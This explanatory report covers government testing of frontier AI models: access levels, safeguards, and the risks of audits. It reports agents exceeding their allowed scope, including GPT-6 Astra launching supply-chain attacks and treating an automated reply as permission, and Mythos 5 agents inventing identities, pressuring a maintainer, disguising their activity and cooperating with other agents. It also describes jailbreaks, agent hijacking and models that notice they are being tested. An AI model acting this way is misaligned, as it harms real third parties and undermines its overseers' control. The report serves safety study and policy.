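# Government access to frontier AI models for auditing, and whether audits can be used to pressure developers

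## What is a government audit of a frontier model?

In a government audit of a frontier AI model, a public body, or someone working for it, examines the model or its developer's claims about it. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides how to release it. Usually, government scientists use a new model days or weeks before the public does, to test whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. In the United States and the United Kingdom, developers take part by agreement.

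*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "frontier" to general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the best in existence, so a model can lose the label without changing.

A frontier model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and retrain the model on their own machines without asking the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, and customers send in requests and get answers back. Some other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Since governments can download these open models too, the question of access mostly concerns closed ones.

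### The bodies that test

The main American tester is a centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). At the end of September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

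The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and defends the government's most sensitive networks. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, its director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model can be at the frontier in the ordinary sense and still not be "covered". In August 2026 the agency's deputy director said that it wanted access to all the models. Such access could go well beyond an audit. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* noted that it could mean a company-hosted service, a copy running in a government-controlled environment, or a tool for testing the security of classified networks.

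The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The major developers give it models before deployment under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In autumn 2026 it was testing the newest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

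The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under a statute, the EU's AI Act, while the other three rely on agreements. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's duties. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators.

### Four layers of safeguards

Safeguards are the developer's measures against harmful use. For example, a customer might ask a model to find a flaw in the software that runs a town's water pumps and write a program that exploits it, and the model might be capable of doing so.

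One layer is the usage policy, the developer's written rules on what the model may be used for. The customer already accepted it when they opened the account, perhaps without reading it. The policy forbids attacks on infrastructure. It can't block them by itself, but it gives the developer grounds to close an account or end a contract.

When the request arrives, a classifier scores it for signs of harm and blocks it if the score is above a set threshold. The classifier is a separate program, usually much smaller than the model. A second classifier may check the model's answer. A low threshold blocks more harmful text, but it also blocks the utility's own engineers, who have good reason to ask nearly the same question.

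If the request gets past the classifier, the model itself will probably decline, because developers train their models to refuse requests of this sort. This training can fail. The customer might present the request as a classroom exercise, or claim to work for the utility, until some wording gets through. Such a wording is called a jailbreak.

A customer might instead split the job into twenty questions, each innocent on its own. No check on a single message will catch this, so the developer also uses account monitoring, in which staff and software look for patterns across an account's history. They can suspend the user, though often only after the model has answered some of the questions.

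Trained refusals are in the model's weights, while classifiers and monitoring run around the model on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore switch off the classifiers and monitoring for one customer and leave them on for everyone else. To remove the refusals, it has to supply a different version of the model, which researchers call "helpful-only" because it never went through the training that teaches a model to refuse. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines still gets the refusals, but not the developer's classifiers or monitoring.

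Government testers often work without some of these layers. NIST said in May 2026 that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. This helps because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could have done.

### Three activities under one name

Testing a model's capabilities means finding out the most it can do. For the water pumps, a tester would build a simulated control network, have the model try to break into it and count how often it succeeds. Much of the work is elicitation, which means using good instructions, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the model's full ability, because a test without enough of this effort can make a dangerous model look safe.

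These tests can themselves be dangerous. UK AISI gave AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) internet access during cyber evaluations, to match what a real attacker would have. Some agents then acted against real people and organisations. The Indian Express reported in August 2026 that one agent invented online identities to pose as a human while it sought approval to run malicious code on a live website. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and by 1 October it could resume most evaluation activity, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

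To test whether the safeguards hold, the tester instead leaves the classifiers and refusals on and attacks them to see what gets through and how much skill it takes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both let UK AISI and CAISI do this on several versions of their classifiers, and have supplied details of the design and known weaknesses. Neither kind of test can replace the other, because a model that fails to produce the pump exploit may be incapable of it or may be well guarded, and a tester who sees only the finished product often cannot tell which.

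An audit can also check a developer's practices and claims, which is closest to what an accountant would call an audit. The auditor might check whether the company monitors accounts as it has announced, which employees can use the version of the model without refusals, and whether anyone overruled a bad test result. This requires records and interviews, because querying the model can't answer these questions. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for this broader work, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that isolated model tests are insufficient because harm can come from a model that the company uses only internally, or from weak information security. They also set out four levels of assurance and place the best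 of current practice at the lowest, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. They judge the two highest levels not yet feasible.

Governments mostly test capabilities, with some testing of safeguards and very little checking of developers' practices. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists a fairly representative set of tasks: voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessments of foreign systems, including a search for hidden backdoors. The list does not include inspecting how American developers make safety decisions. The June executive order, with its classified benchmarks of cyber ability, is narrower still. Agencies usually call their work "evaluation" or "testing", which is more accurate than "audit" for most of what they do.

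### How deep the access goes

Researchers classify access to a model by how much of its internal workings the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers, and sometimes also the reasoning the model writes before answering. Grey-box access adds some internal data and lets the tester retrain the model on examples they choose. White-box access lets the tester see all of the internal workings.

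Deeper access can help a tester find dangerous behavior that questioning alone might miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a tester with black-box access who asks the question a thousand times still has about a 37 percent chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^1000). Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each successive fragment of text. The tester can add these up over the dangerous answer to work out how likely it was, without waiting for the model to produce it. White-box access also lets the tester alter the model's internal state directly, which can expose abilities that no question would have drawn out.

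It also carries the greatest risk for the developer, because a tester who sees that much may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. But the developer can give this access without handing over a copy of the weights, by letting the tester work through an interface to its servers or on its premises.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining these depths with two other things an evaluator needs, information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

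| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: answers and written reasoning, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | Grey-box: log-probabilities, classifier responses, retraining on the tester's data | White-box: full view of internal states, retraining towards any objective, direct tests of the classifiers |
| Information | Outline of training topics, the model's standing instructions, safeguard design and performance, statements about internal test results | Tool configurations and run-time settings, detailed account of the developer's own test methods | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, rules on staff access |
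| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Even without safeguards, a helpful-only model with its classifiers disabled belongs to AL1, the shallowest level of access, because the tester still only sends requests and reads answers. Removing safeguards and giving access to the model's internals are separate concessions, and a developer can make either without the other.

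In practice, evaluators have received parts of a higher access level without all of a lower one. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI classifier scores and design details, which are part of AL2. Yet outside evaluators have sometimes had less time than even AL1 requires. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. According to public information available when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

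More access, time or information can partly make up for a lack of the others. Log-probabilities save time because the tester needs fewer samples. But full internal reports are of little use to a team that has only five days to read them. Some flaws, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), are very hard to find from outside, even for a tester who knows everything about how the developer trained the model.

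The authors match their three levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. This is their own interpretation, and they say the Code allows others.

Even with full access to a model's internals, testers would still need a method for evaluating agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Checking only that an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking, so testers have to review every step.

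How much access does an audit need for its result to be credible? What power does that access give a government over the developer, and does it give any if the testers need the developer's consent?

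## Why would a government want a model without its safeguards?

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a government laboratory tests a model on 100 dangerous tasks, and the model could solve 60 of them if it tried, but its training makes it refuse 70. If it refuses the same share of the tasks it could solve as of those it couldn't, it attempts 30 and solves 18 of them, so it scores 18 percent instead of 60. These numbers are illustrative.

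The 18 percent is roughly what an ordinary customer would get by asking the released product plainly, and it depends heavily on the safeguards. The 60 percent measures the hazard if the safeguards failed. An official deciding whether the product is fit to sell this month needs the first figure, while one deciding how closely to guard the weights, or how fast hospitals have to patch their software, needs the second. An official who confuses them could miss a growing hazard. If the developer's next model could solve 80 percent of the tasks but refused 90 percent of the time, it would score 8 percent, so the published score would fall by more than half while the hazard grew by a third.

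Ignoring the refusals and counting 18 successes in 30 attempts gives the right answer here only because the example spreads the refusals evenly. Developers train models to refuse the most harmful requests, so the 30 attempted tasks are probably the milder ones. Depending on which tasks the model refuses, its success rate on the rest could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. A model can also do badly without openly refusing. Charnock and colleagues note that reading the model's written reasoning can help to tell reluctance from inability, but they still think a commercial product's guardrails can obscure how capable the model is.

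Developers accept this reasoning. In its account of UK AISI's cyber tests, OpenAI wrote that the institute had disabled the classifiers "to measure underlying capability". Similarly, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports GPT-6 Astra's skill at exploiting software flaws using results from a special access programme, not the default product. In May 2026, NIST said that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards to allow thorough evaluation of capabilities and risks that bear on national security.

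### When the safeguards fail

A government could worry less about the 60 percent if it could count on the safeguards to hold, but so far it can't. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025 by DSIT, the department that houses AISI, summarises two years of the institute's tests and says every system tested was still open to some form of bypass. The safeguards had improved, though, and the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

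Several hours of expert work would put off a casual criminal but hardly a foreign intelligence service. Hours of expert work also may not remain the right measure, since AISI announced in February 2026 an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Retraining can also remove a safeguard. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, hoping the model never learns the dangerous ability. AISI tried this on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning (further training on new examples).

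Theft is the most extreme way to get a model without its safeguards. A thief who copied the weights would escape the classifiers and account monitoring, and could then try to train the refusals away. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encryption for Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of a model). These precautions make sense if theft is a real concern, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is.

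Models with published weights give a better idea of what would follow a theft, because anyone can already run them without the outer protections. AISI found the safety measures of the open models it tested largely ineffective, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A long simulated network attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but only $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

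Open models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards can offer protection. AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, a closed model's score without safeguards is a rough forecast of how capable the models anyone can download will be half a year later. AISI cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

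### What a model does unasked

Safeguards can mask what a model does on its own initiative, as well as what people could misuse it to do. AISI's best-known result of September 2026 is about the model's own behavior.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran it through simulated security tests, involving no live systems, with its cyber classifiers off and looked for attacks on software outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When AISI then explicitly limited the task to a list of local systems, Astra still sometimes completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

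Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model ever did. It got an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as permission, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. With the classifiers on, AISI would probably have seen less of it and would have learned more about the classifiers than about the model.

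The 29.2 percent is harder to interpret outside the test. AISI named "simulation awareness" as the main limitation, meaning that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were fake. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or worse because it expects no real person to be harmed. AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

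OpenAI has evidence to the contrary from its own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It describes Astra as the better aligned of the two. Both results may be right, since routine coding work and a hacking exercise without classifiers are very different situations. But a government that had relied only on the developer's figures would have expected Astra to be better than Sol in every situation.

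Removing safeguards doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test, because a model without classifiers can still notice that a network is fake. The obvious check is to read the model's reasoning, but this may be getting less reliable. Campus Technology reports that OpenAI found Astra has become better at controlling what appears in its reasoning. The worry that models behave differently under test is therefore a reason to examine the model's internals, though people often cite it in support of testing without safeguards.

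### Comparing rivals and warning defenders

Governments also want to know how their own country's models compare with foreign ones. NIST says one purpose of its agreements is to gain a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Refusals distort this comparison too. The illustrative model from before can solve 60 percent of the tasks but scores 18. A foreign model that can solve only 40 percent but refuses one request in ten would score 36 and look twice as capable.

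AISI and CAISI made such a comparison in July 2026, when they jointly assessed the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. Comparing countries is the reason least related to safety, because a ranking is useful to a trade official whether or not anyone reduces a risk.

Preparing defences is a stronger reason, and AISI's December 2026 test is a good example. Models with their cyber safeguards off had to gain administrative control of the research section of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through.

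Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

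The UK's National Cyber Security Centre acted on the result at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. A score that mostly reflected refusals would have been a poor basis for this advice.

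The result has large caveats. No security staff watched the simulated network, AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The cyber security centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI said the figures show the models' minimum abilities, and that better tools or bigger budgets could raise them. So a safeguards-off result can overstate the real-world danger while understating the model's ability.

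The warning also came late, since people were already using OpenAI's public versions of the models, which had guardrails. The case shows that these tests help defenders, but they give defenders a head start only if they happen before release.

### What access to the internals adds

A tester who gets a model without refusals or classifiers still has only black-box access. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this isn't enough, and most later work on auditors' access builds on their paper. Charnock and colleagues, who draw on it heavily, explain that a tester can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors.

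White-box access, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, lets a tester read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The tester can also search for weaknesses using gradients, which show how a small change would shift the output, instead of guessing at wordings. Retraining the model on a dangerous task can show whether it already had the ability but refused to use it.

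How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to establish. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, hold that watching a model's behaviour is enough to show that it has a capability, such as breaking into a test network. But behaviour can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test leaves the same record as a model without one. They point to experiments in which a simple detector trained on the model's internal activations caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones, but they don't think methods for reading a model's internals are mature enough to settle such questions alone.

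Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much each added level of access helps an auditor. In their experiments, a small neural network called a probe served as the auditor. They trained it on cases with known answers, then tested it on new ones. They varied how much of the audited model the probe had access to, how many queries it got, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

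The probe was tested on three tasks. In the fairness task, it had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. In the manipulation task, it had to detect when a developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Both tasks used 1,500 or more very small prediction models trained for the study. In the lie-detection task, the probe had to distinguish lies from honest replies in four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

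For manipulation and lies, they scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. "Hidden layers" in the table are the model's successive stages of internal computation.

| Task | Deeper access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10, given a fairly large probe | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
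| Manipulation | Adds about 0.19 AUROC from least to most access | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13 AUROC, each further one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 AUROC without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 AUROC when data is plentiful |

The fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor needs only to collect enough outputs to measure it. In the manipulation task, however, a probe that saw only the final predictions stayed at 0.5 no matter how many queries it had.

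Lie detection falls in between. The probe reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer. Seeing one layer therefore helped slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the probe reached 0.98.

These scores fell from an average of 0.99 to 0.67 when Goyal and colleagues tried the probes on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. On one kind of lie, the probes scored at about chance for two of the language models. More access sometimes made the results worse, plausibly because the probe had learned the quirks of its training examples. The drop should lower confidence in the detection rates that Seth and Sankarapu cite, since a government auditor won't know in advance what kind of deception to train for.

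None of the paper's three tasks tests a dangerous capability, so applying it to government audits takes some inference. A tester can see whether a model can break into a network by watching what it does, much as a fairness gap can be seen in a model's outputs. More attempts and more computing power would therefore probably help a capability tester more than a view of the internals. This fits AISI's finding that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use during a test changes the capability measured.

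### Is less access enough?

For many questions about how dangerous a model is, a tester mostly needs a version that doesn't refuse, with the classifiers for the hazard being tested switched off, plus time and a computing budget. The shallowest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues define covers all of this except the budget. In the Astra test, the cyber classifiers were off because it was a cyber test. A test of hacking gives no reason to switch off the biology filters. A test of the product as sold needs every safeguard on, and an audit of the company's own practices needs no special version of the model.

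Most tests therefore need much less than "unrestricted" access, and a government that asks for it should be able to name the test that requires it. Armed forces have other reasons to want fewer restrictions, but these concern using a model rather than examining it.

Giving evaluators more access than they need also creates risks beyond exposing trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a model without refusals to help with a real cyberattack. Well-meaning evaluators can also do harm. In the AISI cyber evaluation that went wrong in 2026, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, and the other two involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

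It is hard to grant only the access a test needs because nobody knows exactly how much that is beforehand. Goyal and colleagues found that a probe given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on one language model and 0.78 on another. If a rule set auditors' access based on the first model, the auditor of the second would have too little. It seems more sensible to start with the access the question calls for and let testers ask for more when they can show that their results are inconclusive.

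## What happens to the developer's safeguards during an audit?

When a developer gives government testers a model without safeguards, it makes an exception for the testers' accounts. The refusals, classifiers and account monitoring still apply to everyone else unless the developer decides to change the product. People use "access" to describe very different exceptions, from switching off one filter for a week to permanently handing over a copy of the weights.

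### The hand-over, step by step

The developer and the testers first agree on which version of the system the testers get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), one of the fullest public accounts, describes a project that began in May 2025, when UK AISI started attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. It let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It switched off some protections so that the testers could probe the rest separately, and built new configurations as results came in.

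Capability tests usually use either a helpful-only model or the normal model with its classifiers off. The normal model is less work for the developer, but it may still refuse requests. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), UK AISI can switch off the classifiers itself as a "trusted testing partner".

Most outside evaluators send their requests to a model running on the developer's servers, and the weights stay there. But an agent also needs a computer to work on, which often belongs to the tester. In AISI's cyber tests, the agents worked on virtual machines (simulated computers) in the institute's own research environment. A test can therefore depend on the security of both organisations. Testers can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. NIST says its agreements with developers also support testing on classified government networks. If such a network has no connection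 to the developer's servers, it needs its own copy of the model.

An audit agreement can let people outside the agency that signs it query the model. CAISI signs for the US government, but NIST says that evaluators "from across government" may take part. Governments can also try to block other governments' access. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI but reversed this request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

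Testers normally keep a record of what the model did. After one troubled evaluation, AISI's transcripts were complete enough for it to search all the runs, with software and then by hand. What the developer sees is less clear. In the 2025 project, OpenAI's monitoring still flagged the testers' attacks on the full system, although OpenAI had switched off account bans for them. AISI found on 28 July that agents had misbehaved in the July 2026 evaluation, and OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August. OpenAI mentions no alert of its own in those six days. It probably wasn't watching the test closely, but it doesn't say whether it could have.

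Finally, the access has to end, and Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire on an agreed date. This is harder to arrange when an audit has no natural end, as may happen under CAISI's agreements, which also cover assessment after release. If the government holds a copy of the weights, closing an account won't end its access, so the developer has to trust the government to delete the copy.

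### What "unrestricted access" contains

A request for "unrestricted access" can mean any of six permissions, and a developer can grant most of them separately.

| Permission | What the auditor gains | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals | A measure of ability that reluctance doesn't distort | The one safeguard that travels with the model |
| No classifiers | Answers that a filter would have cut off | The means to block a harmful request as it arrives |
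| No monitoring by the developer | Secrecy for the test questions | The chance to notice misuse or a stolen password |
| No limit on purpose | Freedom to follow up an unexpected finding | Grounds to object if the agency uses the model for its own work |
| No time limit | Repeat tests, and comparisons with later models | Automatic expiry of the access |
| Possession of the weights | Full view of the internals, on a network the developer can't reach | Technical control over all of the above |

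An ordinary capability test needs the first permission and part of the second. The other four mostly serve other purposes, though each has some use in an audit.

A government may not want the developer to monitor its testing, because its questions could reveal which weapon or network it is worried about. But if the developer stops monitoring, it can't tell a tester from a thief who has stolen the tester's password. Either the government or a third party that both sides trust must then do the monitoring. A request that the developer not monitor is defensible if someone else will, but much harder to defend otherwise.

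Lifting the limit on what the model may be used for helps an auditor least. If testers looking for hacking ability notice that the model is surprisingly good at impersonating officials, they should be able to investigate that. An agreement that lets them "assess risks to national security" would already cover it, so they don't need permission to use the model for any purpose. The wider permission mainly adds the option of using the test version for operational work, which is a separate activity with its own rules.

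Time is a more reasonable request, because short tests miss things. Under the June 2026 order, the government can get up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", organisations selected for early access. The EU Code's standard is at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, so a test of that minimum length would just fit within the American limit. But a developer could offer less than 30 days.

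Giving an auditor a copy of the weights differs from other forms of access because the developer would have no technical means of enforcing limits on its use. A contract could still restrict the purpose and the period. An auditor can get nearly all of the same evidence without a copy, since even white-box access doesn't require one. But a copy makes the auditor independent of the developer, who can no longer withdraw the model in the middle of a test or quietly replace it with another version.

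### Why the safeguards go back on

Testers measure what a model can do, and they also attack the product with its safeguards on to find out whether the public can use those abilities.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, with its protections switched on. In July 2025 it found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and pose as the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If the protections had been switched off, CAISI could still have found the two flaws, but it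 would have missed the more important finding, which was how to get past the protections.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in rounds. AISI broke a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again, with meetings roughly every week until after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others exposed places where harmful text could get in or out without passing through a filter.

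When AISI attacked the full system, the filters were on but the bans were off. This let its testers work faster than a criminal, who would keep losing accounts. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch and ban anyone who tried to develop such an attack on the real product. That seems plausible for one person with one account. An attacker who spread the work over hundreds of accounts would be harder to catch, and a test without bans can't show whether the monitoring would stop them.

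Testers can measure capability on an early version of the model, before the developer has finished the safeguards, but a test of the safeguards is of little use unless it is run on something close to the final product. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during a 20-day evaluation, so the version testers examined can differ from the one people end up using. Auditors who report on safeguards should therefore identify the exact version and settings they tested.

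The 2025 tests left public users better protected. These users never had access to the helpful-only model, and AISI judged that their safeguards became substantially stronger.

### The AISI tests of July 2026

The clearest warning about such tests comes from AISI's own work. In late July 2026, it ran seven models through two simulated networks to compare an established network with a new one, leaving internet access on and switching the cyber classifiers off. In 10 of the 122 runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations on the live internet.

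In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance.

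Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this; they were trying to solve the exercise. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve without going beyond it, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI had not given them rules for using the internet because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend). That training was evidently not enough. Refusals protect against harmful requests, but this request was legitimate.

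Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, about 21 percent of the 43 runs in which AISI used that model. The other involved GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 percent of its 35 runs. These figures don't measure how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, along with accounts that later agents found and used. In its run, Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left in the open. A government that tests several companies' models in the same place can create a risk that none of the companies would create alone.

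The agents didn't break out of their virtual machines, and AISI says they never tried. The isolation protected AISI's own systems, but the open internet connection left outside systems exposed. The developers' classifiers were off, so the main remaining check was AISI's general security monitoring. It detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, after the activity had gone on for up to three days. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

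As a result, AISI has since adopted live monitoring and tighter internet limits. The monitoring is meant to block actions outside a run's scope as they happen. Anyone who wants internet access for a test now has to justify it; AISI already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It has also added checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI said it would review how it handles testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects of testers on monitoring and on when to stop a test.

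In another case from the same month, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told the models that they had no internet access. Irregular believed this itself, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The made-up target of the exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site. Testers need to check from inside the test machine that the network is closed.

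### Leaks, insiders and secret questions

Access to a helpful-only model is also worth stealing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that remote testing often requires developers to expose login credentials over the internet, that stolen credentials are among the most common ways into an organisation, and that leaked keys can work for months. Anyone who stole a tester's key would have the same access as the tester. Accounts that expire reduce this risk, as does giving each tester only the access their task needs ("least privilege").

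For the most sensitive work, Charnock, Williams and colleagues prefer on-site testing. Testers work in a secure room on the developer's own devices, with an escort and a log of every action. There is then no key to steal over the internet, and the developer can cut off access at once. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, tried a version of this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. The drawback is that visitors may overhear things unrelated to their tests, such as plans for an unannounced product.

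Insiders are a different problem, because a tester who means harm already has permission. Vetting helps, and so does dividing the work so that no one person controls all of it. An audit trail, which records who connected and what they did, makes misuse easier to detect and may deter it. But the trail can contain successful attacks on the safeguards and detailed answers about pathogens, so it needs protection as strong as the model's.

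A tester can also leak a developer's secrets unintentionally. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several developers may carry know-how from one to another. This applies especially to a national institute, which examines every major rival. Non-disclosure agreements protect documents fairly well, but engineers will still remember good ideas they have seen. Some regulators therefore restrict where examiners can work next. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised.

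Information can also flow from the auditor to the developer. If a test runs on the developer's servers, the developer could train its next model on the questions, either on purpose or because old logs ended up in the training data. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer has an incentive to get a low score, and it could make the model look safer to outsiders by training it to fail or refuse those exact questions. With most benchmarks the worry is the opposite, that a model which has seen the questions will score too high.

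The simplest remedy is to write new questions for each test, although this is slow and makes results harder to compare over time. The problem is most acute with the NSA's benchmarks because they are classified. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who take part may need staff with security clearances. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning which tasks the model passed.

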